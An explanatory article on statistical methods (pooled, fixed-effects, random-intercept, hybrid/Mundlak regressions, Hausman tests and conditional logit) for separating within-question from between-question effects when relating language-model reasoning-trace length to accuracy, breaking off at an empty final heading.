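# Separating within-instance from between-instance effects when evaluating model explanations and reasoning traces

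## What are within-instance and between-instance effects?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Many current models write a good deal of text before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it, and sometimes drop it and start again. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. An explanation is text that a model gives a reader to justify an answer, and it may differ from the trace that came before it. Both can help people who monitor models see how a model got to its answer, but only if the text is faithful. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines text as faithful if it reflects the process by which the model actually reaches its answer.

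Length is the easiest property of a reasoning trace to measure, and researchers have correlated it with accuracy, human thinking time and signs of misbehaviour. The meaning of such a correlation depends on which attempts they compared. An instance is one question, problem or task, and an attempt is one run of a model on it. A within-instance effect is the difference in outcome between longer and shorter attempts at the same instance. A between-instance effect is the difference in average outcome between instances whose attempts are longer or shorter on average. The two effects can differ in size and even in sign, and a correlation over attempts pooled from many instances mixes them.

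Observing a within-instance effect requires several attempts at the same question. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model with the same settings produces a different trace each time. Repeated sampling is often done for practical reasons, as in self-consistency, a method in which the model answers several times and the most common answer becomes the final one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight attempts per problem to study this kind of voting. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, drew 16 per question so that they could compare traces with the question held constant.

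### Why some traces are longer than others

Trace length varies for four reasons, and a single dataset can contain all of them.

Questions differ in difficulty, and harder ones tend to need more steps and more checking and to lead to more false starts. On *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning with maps and street views, Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew steadily longer from the easy items to the hard ones. But this is only a tendency. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write far too much on trivial problems and too little on complex ones.

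Trace length also varies between models. Two fine-tuned versions of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B wrote short traces of nearly constant length on *m2sv*, whatever the difficulty, even though the tuning had raised their accuracy. On a scatter plot that included both them and Gemini, part of the spread in length would reflect the models' writing habits rather than difficulty. Token counts aren't directly comparable either, because models split text into tokens differently, so Feng and colleagues counted characters.

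Attempts also vary naturally when the model, question and settings all stay the same, and this variation can be large. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems by two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

Finally, an experimenter can impose a length with a prompt, a token limit or an effort setting. A trace shortened this way may differ from one that is naturally short. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, warn that a shortened trace may only show that the model stopped sooner. For example, a trace that ends at 2,000 tokens because the model had finished is complete, but one cut off by a 2,000-token limit may be only the first half of a longer trace.

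Outcomes also vary at several levels. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the variance in benchmark results to structure, mainly item difficulty and how systems perform on particular benchmarks and particular items. Repeating a whole run accounted for about 1%, and roughly a quarter remained unexplained. In data like these, differences between questions and systems can easily obscure differences between attempts.

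### Two questions, three slopes

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at an easy question and 20 at a hard one, with these invented results:

| Question | Trace length (tokens) | Attempts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

An extra 1,000 tokens is associated with a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 on the easy question and from 0.2 to 0.3 on the hard one, so the within-instance slope is +0.10 per 1,000 tokens for both.

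The between slope uses each question's averages instead of its individual attempts. The easy question has a mean length of 1,500 tokens and an accuracy of 0.85, while the hard one has a mean length of 4,500 tokens and an accuracy of 0.25. Accuracy falls by 0.60 over 3,000 tokens, so the between slope is −0.20 per 1,000 tokens.

A straight line fitted through all 40 attempts, with no record of which question each belongs to, has a slope of −0.17. This pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, and the weights are the shares of the variance in length that lie within and between questions. Each attempt sits 500 tokens from its question's mean, and each question's mean sits 1,500 tokens from the overall mean of 3,000. In thousands of tokens, squared, that is 0.25 against 2.25, or one tenth against nine tenths:

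0.1 × (+0.10) + 0.9 × (−0.20) = −0.17

Longer attempts did better on both questions, but an analyst who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that every extra 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points.

The within slope is positive here for contrast; the gap in *ShorterBetter* runs in the opposite direction. In a real model, the relationship between length and accuracy can also vary by question, and a single within slope averages over that variation. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy hardly changed with length on the hardest questions and dropped only slightly, for very long traces, on the easy ones. On questions the model could solve some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts and fell on either side.

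### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

The reversal in the table is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or changes sign when the population is divided into groups. It is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces the paper's figures for a medical treatment given to 40 of 52 people. Half of the treated recovered, and so did half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. But the treated recovered more often than the untreated among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (about 44% against 40%).

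These results are possible because the treated and untreated groups had different proportions of men and women. Men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and women made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. The treated group therefore had a larger share of patients who were less likely to recover, much as the long traces in the table come from the harder question.

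The association in Simpson's example vanished but did not reverse. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* shows a full reversal in a stylised version of the Berkeley graduate admissions case. Women had a higher acceptance rate than men in both faculties (97% vs 91% in one, 33% vs 20% in the other) but a lower rate overall (78% vs 84%), because more of them had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

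The ecological fallacy is the related mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In 1950, the sociologist Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* criticized studies that did this with percentages correlated across districts or states, though the phrase "ecological fallacy" came later. One of his examples uses the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was small but positive, at +0.118. Across states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterates was −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, as would be expected if immigrants had settled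 mostly where native-born literacy was high.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the correlations. Let r be the correlation over all individuals, r_w the average correlation within areas, and η² the share of a variable's variance that lies between areas. The correlation of the area averages is then

r_e = [r − r_w √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²))] / (η_X η_Y)

In the two-question example, r is −0.54, r_w is +0.13, and r_e is −1 because it is computed from only two points and the line through them slopes downward. The formula also shows why coarser groups usually give larger correlations, as in the move from states to divisions. Averaging model results over whole benchmarks can make correlations larger in the same way.

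Resck and colleagues measured how much a language model's answer relied on its reasoning trace by replacing one word in the trace with its opposite and recording how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. Across the averages for eight languages, on questions that mostly test knowledge, reliance correlated with the model's confidence in its answer at −0.97. Across individual answers within a language, the correlation was −0.01. The individual answers therefore give no sign that a model relies more on its trace when it is unsure of a particular answer, although one would have guessed so from the averages alone.

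### Difficulty as a common cause

Whether to trust the pooled figure or the divided one depends on the causal relationships behind the data, which the numbers alone can't establish. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, describes a second example from Simpson's own paper, about a pack of cards, in which the combined table gave "the sensible answer" and dividing it was misleading. For trace length, the causal relationships are easy to draw.

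Longer reasoning traces can go with wrong answers across a set of questions even if length has no effect on correctness. Harder questions draw longer traces, and models get them wrong more often. Difficulty is then a confounder, a common cause that produces an association between two things whether or not either affects the other. Feng and colleagues give this as their reason for distrusting raw correlations, and add that subject matter can have the same effect. For example, algebra questions might need longer traces and also have lower accuracy.

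Pearl's back-door criterion for such diagrams sets two conditions for dividing the data by a third variable. The variable must not be an effect of the supposed cause, and holding it constant must block every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. The identity of the question meets the first condition because the question is fixed before the model writes the trace. Holding it constant also blocks any path through difficulty, topic, wording or answer format, because these are the same for every attempt at one question. It does not block a path through something that varies between attempts, such as a wrong first step that both lengthens the trace and leads to a wrong answer.

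Adjusting for a variable on the causal path removes the part of the effect that passes through it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examines how directly a model's internal states travel from the start of a trace to its end. In the raw data on programming problems, harder problems had less direct paths, but after adjusting for trace length, they had more direct ones. Length is on the causal path here because harder problems produce longer traces, and longer traces look less direct almost automatically. The adjusted figure is useful, but it describes only the part of the relation that does not run through length, rather than the full effect of difficulty.

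### What each effect is good for

Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust can use a between effect, because trace length can predict errors without causing them. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) propose length as a standard baseline because collecting it takes no extra work. They score it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over ten datasets, length scored within two or three points of the model's stated confidence. They report that the signal remains after they adjust for difficulty, so it may not be only a between effect.

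A between effect depends on the mix of questions, so a threshold that works on one set may well fail on the next. Althoubi found an AUROC as high as 0.965 on one set of competition mathematics problems, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice benchmarks. In all eight models, length predicted less well outside the benchmark used for fitting, by 0.079 to 0.220. This problem also affects other measures of uncertainty, many of which are affected by length even though they aren't designed to measure it. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports its score both with and without a control for length.

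A between effect can also be used for routing, which means sending questions that a model will probably fail to a stronger model or a person. However, ranking questions well does not guarantee that routing will improve results. Althoubi cites a system that routed questions among three tiers of model by confidence and scored 0.36, while using the middle tier for every question would have scored 0.40.

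Several attempts at one question all share its difficulty, so only within-question differences can help choose among them. When Althoubi weighted votes by confidence signals, including trace length, none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighting seldom changed the winning answer, so this is weak evidence about length itself. Still, a signal's high score across a whole benchmark clearly did not guarantee that it would help on a single question.

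A claim about how longer reasoning affects an answer requires at least a comparison between attempts at the same question. It also requires either an argument that the long and short attempts differed only in length or an experiment that set the length. A developer who sees the pooled slope of −0.17 might cap every trace at 2,000 tokens, hoping to raise accuracy on the hard question to that of the easy one. The cap doesn't make the hard question easier, and if the within-question slope of +0.10 reflects a real effect of length, the model will get it right less often.

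## How do regression models separate the two effects?

The within and between slopes are easy to compute by hand for two questions, but researchers fit a regression when there are hundreds. The regression's slope may be the within slope, the between slope or a mixture, depending on how the regression treats the question. Most of the methods come from economics and the social sciences, where the data are often repeated observations of the same people or countries. The algebra is the same when questions replace people or countries and attempts replace years.

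Let y_ij be 1 if attempt j on question i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let x_ij be the length of its trace in thousands of tokens. Each question has n attempts, and ȳ_i and x̄_i are the averages over them. The term e_ij is what the regression leaves unexplained. All the regressions here are linear, so a slope is a change in the share of right answers. Logistic regressions suit a right-or-wrong outcome better, but some of this algebra doesn't hold for them.

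### Pooled regression

The simplest regression ignores the questions altogether:

y_ij = a + b x_ij + e_ij

Its slope is the covariance of length and correctness divided by the variance of length. An attempt's distance from the overall mean length has two parts: its distance from its question's mean, and that mean's distance from the overall one. Correctness splits in the same way. When the parts are multiplied out, the cross-terms cancel, because deviations from a question's own mean sum to zero. The covariance is therefore a within part plus a between part. If S_W and S_B are the variances of length within and between questions, and b_W and b_B are the two slopes, then

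b_pooled = (S_W b_W + S_B b_B) / (S_W + S_B)

In the two-question example, the variances were in a ratio of one to nine, which gave the pooled slope of −0.17. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, give the same formula and call the result a "potentially uninterpretable weighted average". A benchmark with a wider range of difficulty usually has a larger S_B, which moves the pooled slope closer to the between slope even if the language model behaves as before. Two papers could therefore report different pooled slopes for the same model just because their benchmarks contain different questions.

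### Fixed effects

A fixed-effects regression gives every question its own intercept:

y_ij = α_i + b x_ij + e_ij

Averaging this equation over a question's attempts gives ȳ_i = α_i + b x̄_i + ē_i, and subtracting the average from the original leaves

y_ij − ȳ_i = b (x_ij − x̄_i) + (e_ij − ē_i)

The intercept drops out, along with everything else that stays constant across attempts at the question, measured or not. This leaves the within slope, which is +0.10 in the example. The intercepts are 0.70 for the easy question and −0.20 for the hard one. Accuracy cannot be negative, so the line describes only lengths near the observed ones and cannot be extended to a trace of zero tokens.

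Feng and colleagues applied this method to reasoning traces. For each question, they subtracted the mean trace length from each trace's length, did the same for correctness, and correlated the differences.

A fixed-effects regression can't estimate a slope for anything that is constant across attempts at a question, such as the question's topic or a human rating of its difficulty.

A less obvious problem is how the regression averages over questions. If question i has its own slope b_i and its attempts vary in length with variance s_i², the estimate is

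b_FE = Σ s_i² b_i / Σ s_i²

Questions on which the model's traces vary a lot in length therefore dominate the fixed-effects slope. Suppose the traces on one question are each 500 tokens above or below their mean length and have a slope of +0.10, while those on another are each 1,500 tokens above or below theirs and have a slope of −0.05. The variances are again in a ratio of one to nine, so the fixed-effects slope is −0.035, whereas the plain average of the two slopes is +0.025. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who wants to know what happens on a typical question needs the plain average.

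A fixed-effects model gives no weight to a question whose traces all have the same length. In *The Role of the Propensity Score in Fixed Effect Models*, Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2018) make the general point that fixed effects do not estimate the average effect if effects differ between groups and some groups have no variation in treatment.

### Random intercepts

A random-intercept regression also lets questions differ, but it treats their differences as draws from a common distribution:

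y_ij = a + b x_ij + u_i + e_ij

Here u_i has mean zero and variance σ_u², and e_ij has variance σ_e². The analyst estimates one variance instead of hundreds of intercepts, but has to assume that u_i is unrelated to length. That assumption fails if hard questions, which have low values of u_i, tend to have longer traces.

The size of the resulting error depends on how the fitting works. Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, a working paper published in 1978, describes it as subtracting part of each group's mean. The regression is an ordinary one of y_ij − θȳ_i on x_ij − θx̄_i, where

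θ = 1 − √(σ_e² / (σ_e² + nσ_u²))

With θ at 0, nothing is subtracted and the result is the pooled regression. With θ at 1, it is fixed effects. For anything in between, the transformed length can be written as

x_ij − θx̄_i = (x_ij − x̄_i) + (1 − θ) x̄_i

The within part survives whole and the between part shrinks by the factor 1 − θ. Correctness shrinks in the same way, so the between part of the covariance, and of the variance, shrinks by (1 − θ)². The slope is then

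b_RI = (S_W b_W + (1 − θ)² S_B b_B) / (S_W + (1 − θ)² S_B)

This is the pooled formula with the between-question variance scaled down, so a random intercept alone reduces but does not remove the influence of differences between questions.

To see how much is left, take a larger invented benchmark with the same slopes and length variances as the two-question example, and let σ_e² be 0.15 and σ_u² be 0.05:

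| Attempts per question | θ | Weight on the within slope | Random-intercept slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 23% | −0.13 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 46% | −0.06 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 79% | +0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 97% | +0.09 |

The slope changes sign somewhere between 20 and 100 attempts, although the language model and the questions are the same in every row. With the 16 attempts per question that Feng and colleagues drew, it would be −0.08. The distortion may be smaller with real variances, but the example shows why including a random intercept for each question is not enough to establish that a slope measures a within-question effect. Feng and colleagues also fitted a mixed model of this kind, adapted for right-or-wrong outcomes, so their fixed-effects correlations are safer evidence about within-question differences.

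The blended slope approaches the within slope when nσ_u² is large compared with σ_e², or when most of the variation in length lies within questions. *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models* (Lee, 1978) describes the first case for people observed over many periods. Bell and colleagues express the same weighting in terms of precision, with each slope weighted by one over its squared standard error. More attempts per question make the within slope more precise, but they do little for the between slope once the number of questions limits its precision.

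*Between- and Within-Cluster Covariate Effects in the Analysis of Clustered Data* (Neuhaus and Kalbfleisch, 1998) showed that the problem extends beyond linear regression. Standard mixed models estimate a weighted average of the two effects, while conditional likelihood, the counterpart of fixed effects for outcomes such as right or wrong, estimates only the within effect. θ also depends on variances that the analyst has to estimate, and *Between- and Within-Cluster Covariate Effects and Model Misspecification* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2008) examines how falsely assuming equal slopes also affects the variance estimates.

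### The hybrid and Mundlak models

The remedy is to give the two parts of length their own slopes. The hybrid model does this directly:

y_ij = a + b_W (x_ij − x̄_i) + b_B x̄_i + u_i + e_ij

In the example, the hybrid model returns +0.10 and −0.20. The deviation and the mean are uncorrelated by construction, so differences between questions can't affect b_W. Bell and colleagues report that the within slope and its standard error are identical to those from a fixed-effects model. Unlike fixed effects, the hybrid model also estimates the between slope and can include question-level predictors such as topic.

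Paul Allison popularised the name "hybrid" for this method in books published in 2005 and 2009. In a later post on the Statistical Horizons blog, he credits the method to Neuhaus and Kalbfleisch and prefers the name "between-within".

The Mundlak model, named after the economist Yair Mundlak, uses the raw length and adds the question's mean:

y_ij = a + b_W x_ij + b_C x̄_i + u_i + e_ij

Multiplying out the hybrid model gives b_W x_ij + (b_B − b_W) x̄_i, so the two models are equivalent and b_C = b_B − b_W. In the example, b_C is −0.20 − 0.10 = −0.30, so mistaking it for the between slope of −0.20 would overstate that slope's magnitude by half.

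The −0.30 compares attempts of equal length on different questions. For a 3,000-token attempt, the fitted lines give a probability of being right of 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00 on the easy question and −0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10 on the hard one. Dividing the gap of 0.90 by the 3,000-token difference between the questions' mean lengths gives 0.30 per 1,000 tokens.

Social scientists call b_C a contextual effect, and sometimes it is the effect they want to estimate. Allison (2017), in *Using “Between-Within” Models to Estimate Contextual Effects*, describes a study of women's employment in about 50 countries. Paula England, who co-wrote the study, wanted to know whether living in a more Muslim country matters regardless of a woman's own religion. The Mundlak coefficient estimates this effect because it holds her own religion constant, which the hybrid model's between slope does not do.

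The contextual effect is less meaningful for reasoning traces, because an attempt can't move to another question the way a woman could move to another country. Bell and colleagues make the same objection for repeated observations of one person, and prefer the between slope there.

Both models rely on the question's mean length, which is an estimate when there are only a few attempts. A question might have a high mean because it is hard, or because two of its five traces happened to be unusually long. This chance variation pulls the between slope towards the within slope, but in a linear regression it does not affect the within slope.

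### Testing whether the slopes differ

Hausman's paper is best known for a test of the random-intercept assumption. If question effects really are unrelated to length, fixed effects and a random intercept estimate the same slope, and the random intercept does so more precisely. If they are related, only the random-intercept slope goes wrong in this way. The test therefore compares the gap with its variance:

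H = (b_FE − b_RI)² / (Var(b_FE) − Var(b_RI))

With one predictor, H follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the assumption holds. The variances can be subtracted without a covariance term, even though the two estimates come from the same data. Hausman argued that this works because the most precise estimate must be uncorrelated with the gap between the two. If it were correlated, adding or subtracting a small fraction of the gap would give an even more precise estimate.

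Hausman's own example used the wages of 629 male high school graduates over six years. The variances gave a θ of 0.727, so the random-effects estimates still contained a good deal of the difference between people. The estimated wage loss after unemployment in the previous year was about 2.8% with random effects and 0.4% with fixed effects. The test statistic, in a version for ten predictors, was 12.99, above the 2.32 needed for significance at the 1% level.

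The Mundlak version is simpler because it only requires fitting the Mundlak model and testing whether b_C is zero. Since b_C is the between slope minus the within slope, this makes it clear that the Hausman test checks whether the two slopes are equal. Bell and colleagues complain that researchers routinely misuse the Hausman test as a rule for choosing between fixed and random effects. The Mundlak version also avoids a practical problem, which is that the estimated difference in variances in the Hausman test can be negative. Stata's *hausman* manual page recommends special options for that case. Arellano (1993), in *On the testing of correlated effects with panel data*, recasts the comparison as a test on added terms in an ordinary regression and suggests robust versions.

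A significant result is to be expected for trace length, since harder questions tend to draw longer traces and more errors. A non-significant result on a small benchmark may only mean that the between slope is imprecise. *Hausman's Specification Test for Panel Data* (2024) adds that rejection is a sign of misspecification and does not show that the fixed-effects estimate is correct. For example, if a wrong first step makes an attempt both longer and more likely to fail, the within slope is a misleading measure of the effect of length, and neither version of the test would reveal the problem.

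### The dispute over fixed and random effects

McNeish and Kelley (2019), in *Fixed Effects Models Versus Mixed Effects Models for Clustered Data*, describe "rigid disciplinary preferences" in the choice of model: psychologists and education researchers, for instance, generally prefer mixed models, which include random intercepts, while economists tend to prefer fixed effects models.

Hausman gave the economists' case for fixed effects in 1976. Random effects require that the units be interchangeable draws and that their effects be unrelated to the predictors, and he thought applied problems were unlikely to meet either condition. Fixed effects give less precise estimates, but that is worth accepting to remove a bias of unknown size.

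Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, rejected the choice between fixed and random effects. As Lee recounts the argument, the distinction is arbitrary, and the two estimates had differed only because researchers ignored the correlation between unit effects and predictors. When the model includes the unit means to account for that correlation, the random-effects estimate equals the within estimate, so there is only one estimator.

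Lee thought this went too far, because the correlation is an omitted-variable problem and the omitted variable need not be the unit's mean. If the effects are correlated with only some of the predictors, adding every mean throws away useful information about the others. If there is no correlation, the random-effects estimate differs from the within estimate and is better. Lee conceded that the within estimate may be preferable where the correlation persists.

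More recently, Bell and Jones (2014), in *Explaining Fixed Effects*, challenged fixed effects as the default, and Bell and colleagues later recommended starting all multilevel analyses with the hybrid model. They regard it as a random-effects model because the intercepts come from a distribution. Many econometricians would not, because they use "random" to mean uncorrelated with the predictors, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. Bell and colleagues still accept fixed effects when researchers have no interest in group-level variables, when slopes do not vary, or when there are very few groups.

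Some bias may also be tolerable. The Incidental Economist's *Fixed vs. random effects* summarises simulations by Clark and Linzer, who found that when a predictor varies mainly within units, the choice between fixed and random effects matters only if the predictor's correlation with the unit effects is extremely high. This is because a small S_B gives the between slope little weight in the blend formula. But a benchmark with questions ranging from trivial to very hard will tend to have a large S_B.

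In a linear regression, fixed effects and the hybrid model give the same estimate of the within slope, so the choice between them matters little for that slope. The hybrid model is useful if one also wants to estimate the between slope or include question-level predictors. A plain random-intercept model is hard to defend for trace length, because there is good reason to expect the within and between slopes to differ.

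### Varying slopes and standard errors

All these regressions so far have a single within slope, yet the relation between length and accuracy can differ by question, as *To Think or Not to Think* found. A random-slope model allows for this:

y_ij = a + (b_W + v_i)(x_ij − x̄_i) + b_B x̄_i + u_i + e_ij

Question i has the slope b_W + v_i, where v_i has variance σ_v². Each question's slope now also counts in the average in proportion to 1 / (σ_v² + σ_e² / (n s_i²)). If the slopes differ greatly, σ_v² dominates and the questions count almost equally. In the earlier example with slopes of +0.10 and −0.05, the estimate would move from −0.035 towards the plain average of +0.025.

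Leaving out random slopes can make an estimate look far too certain. Bell and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Reinhart and Rogoff's study of public debt and economic growth. Allowing the slope to differ by country left the estimate at −0.021 but tripled its standard error, from 0.003 to 0.009. In a reanalysis of a study of democracy and tariffs, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and one country, Bangladesh, was driving it.

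Random slopes need a lot of data, and some statisticians warn against fitting more of them than the data can support. Bell and colleagues suggest at least trying one for the main predictor. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which assigns language models short or long reasoning, goes further and gives every model and every item its own intercept and length slope. This guards against an average result produced by a single model or by the way the items were grouped.

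Standard errors raise a related problem. Twenty attempts at one question are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about questions in general. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the errors within each question before squaring them. For fixed effects, with x̃_ij as the deviation of length from its question mean and ê_ij as the residual, the variance of the slope is roughly

Σ_i (Σ_j x̃_ij ê_ij)² / (Σ_i Σ_j x̃_ij²)²

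If a question's true slope differs from the average, its residuals all shift its inner sum in the same direction, which increases the standard error. The approximation needs a reasonable number of questions, and even then it may be inadequate. In simulations with 30 or 60 groups, Bell and colleagues found that robust standard errors did little to correct for missing random slopes.

Clustering standard errors changes only the estimated uncertainty around a slope. The pooled slope would still be −0.17, and it would still mostly reflect differences between questions.

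### Regressing length on correctness

Some researchers turn the regression round and ask how much longer right attempts are than wrong ones:

x_ij = α_i + g y_ij + e_ij

In the two-question data, right answers average 2,227 tokens and wrong ones 3,944, so regressing length on correctness gives a pooled slope of −1,717 tokens. With fixed effects, the slope is +159 tokens. The signs match those of the original regression because each slope has the same covariance in its numerator as its counterpart. However, the slopes are not reciprocals of each other. The reciprocal of the original within slope, +0.10 per 1,000 tokens, is 10,000 tokens, but the actual within-question gap is 159. The product of the two within slopes is the squared within correlation, here about 0.016.

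Reversing the regression so that correctness predicts length also changes how much each question counts. A question with a share p_i of right answers now has a weight proportional to p_i (1 − p_i), which is largest when the model is right half the time. A question with all right or all wrong answers gets no weight. In the original regression, such a question has a slope of zero but still counts if its traces vary in length, so it pulls the estimate towards zero. The balance between the within-question and between-question effects also shifts, because in the example only 10% of the variance in length lies within questions, compared with 64% of the variance in correctness. Neither regression shows whether length affects correctness or correctness affects length.

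Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, uses the reversed form on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles attempted by people and by language models. The outcome is the logarithm of the time taken or of the trace length, so effects on seconds and tokens can be compared as relative changes. In the language models, the within slope was −0.23 and the between slope −1.21. Correct attempts at a puzzle were about 21% shorter than wrong ones, and traces were about 70% shorter on a puzzle that everyone solves than on one that nobody does. For people, the within slope was positive (+0.24) and the between slope negative (−0.54), as in the invented example.

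### Several models answering the same questions

When several language models answer the same questions, a regression with only question intercepts mixes differences between models with differences between one model's attempts. Suppose one model always writes about 1,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time, while another always writes about 3,000 and is right 80% of the time. The regression then gives a slope of +0.20 in accuracy per 1,000 tokens, even though neither model does better by writing more.

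Adding an intercept for each model removes this. In a balanced design, that means subtracting the question's mean and the model's mean from each length and adding back the overall mean. Questions and models are crossed effects because every model answers every question. Baltagi (2023) extends Mundlak's result to this case, showing that a random-effects regression that includes both sets of means gives the same estimate as a regression with both sets of fixed effects.

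Wang compared several of these estimators on H-ARC. The figures below show how far the language models' slope on correctness lies below the human one:

| Regression | Difference in slopes |
|---|---|
| Puzzle fixed effects | −0.655 |
| Puzzle random intercept | −0.660 |
| Mundlak, with mean correctness | −0.793 |
| Pooled | −0.862 |
| Crossed random effects for puzzle and agent | −0.940 |

All the estimates have the same sign, but the largest is over 40% bigger than the smallest. The random-intercept estimate happens to be almost the same as the fixed-effects estimate. The crossed model's estimate is further from the fixed-effects estimate than the pooled one is. This is possible because, with several predictors, a coefficient in a blended regression need not lie between its within and between values. The Mundlak estimate would match the fixed-effects one exactly if the regression included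 the puzzle mean of every predictor, but Wang describes adding only mean correctness. Clustering the pooled regression by agent instead of by puzzle raised the standard error from 0.073 to 0.089, and Wang notes that seven agents are very few clusters.

Separate intercepts for questions and models don't account for a question being unusually hard for one particular model. That difficulty can make the model write more and fail more often on the question, while other models answer it easily. Removing this effect requires an intercept for every pair of model and question, which requires several attempts by the same model at the same question. Wang had only one attempt per pair, so the language models' within slope comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle.

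## What data does a within-question comparison need?

A straight line is an awkward fit for right-or-wrong outcomes. On the hard question in the invented example, the linear regression has an intercept of −0.20, which can't be a probability. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α_i + β x_ij

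Every extra 1,000 tokens multiplies the odds by e^β, and p_ij stays between 0 and 1. But α_i is harder to remove than in a linear regression, where subtracting each question's mean cancels it. Because the logistic curve isn't straight, the same subtraction removes only part of the question's difficulty.

### Too many intercepts

An analyst can instead estimate every α_i along with β. But only a question's own attempts help estimate its intercept, so adding questions adds intercepts without making the existing ones more precise. Neyman and Scott described this "incidental parameters" problem in 1948. Their result on bias is narrower than people often assume. Greene (2004) points out in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models* that it concerned only the variance estimate in a linear regression, which averages (n − 1)/n of its true value.

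In a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each group, errors in the estimated intercepts bias the slope. Greene simulated 1,000 groups with a true slope of 1.0. The average estimate was 2.02 with two observations per group, 1.38 with five, 1.16 with ten and 1.07 with twenty. Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. If reasoning traces behave like Greene's data, a study with five attempts per question would overstate the slope by more than a third, however many questions it had.

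### Conditional logit

Chamberlain (1980), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, avoids estimating the intercepts by modeling only which attempts were right, given how many were.

Take two attempts at one question, with lengths x₁ and x₂, and suppose exactly one is right. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is

P(1,0) = e^(α + βx₁) / [(1 + e^(α + βx₁))(1 + e^(α + βx₂))]

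P(0,1) has the same denominator, with x₂ in place of x₁ in the numerator. So, given that one of the two is right, the probability that it is the first is

P(1,0) / [P(1,0) + P(0,1)] = e^(βx₁) / (e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

The factor e^α appears in every term and cancels. The question's difficulty affects how many attempts are correct, but when only one of the two is correct, it doesn't affect which one. With more than two attempts, the numerator is e^β raised to the total length of the correct attempts, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every set with the same number of attempts.

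The two-attempt case also explains why Greene's estimate was about double the true value. Let d be the length of the right attempt minus that of the wrong one. Ordinary logistic regression sets α_i to −β(x₁ + x₂)/2, which makes the two probabilities add up to one. The pair's likelihood is then the square of 1 / (1 + e^(−βd/2)), whereas the conditional likelihood is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). Since β appears only as β/2 in the ordinary likelihood, the fitted slope is exactly twice the conditional one.

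With 20 attempts per question, conditional logit and ordinary logistic regression with one intercept per question give similar estimates. On the two-question data, conditional logit gives a slope of 0.61 per 1,000 tokens, so 1,000 extra tokens multiply the odds of being right by about 1.85. Ordinary logistic regression gives a slope of 0.65, which multiplies the odds by about 1.91.

Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, objects that the incidental parameters problem is often illusory, because it depends on whether more data means more groups or more observations per group. If the groups are a fixed set of countries, more observations of each country make the intercepts precise. The same arguably holds for a benchmark, since its questions are fixed and a researcher can always draw more attempts at each one. But Beck still recommends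 conditional logit, because ordinary logit becomes less accurate as the number of parameters rises, even when the data grow in proportion. In simulations with 20 observations per group, ordinary logit's typical error was 14% larger than conditional logit's when there were 20 groups, and 40% larger when there were 100. Conditional logit has numerical problems only when groups have hundreds of observations, and ordinary logit works well at that size.

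Conditional logit doesn't estimate intercepts, which are needed to convert its slope β into percentage points. An odds ratio of 1.85 raises a success rate of 50% to 65%, but a rate of 99% only to about 99.5%. To recover the intercepts, Beck estimates β by conditional logit, then fits the ordinary regression with β fixed at that value.

### Why the hybrid model can disagree

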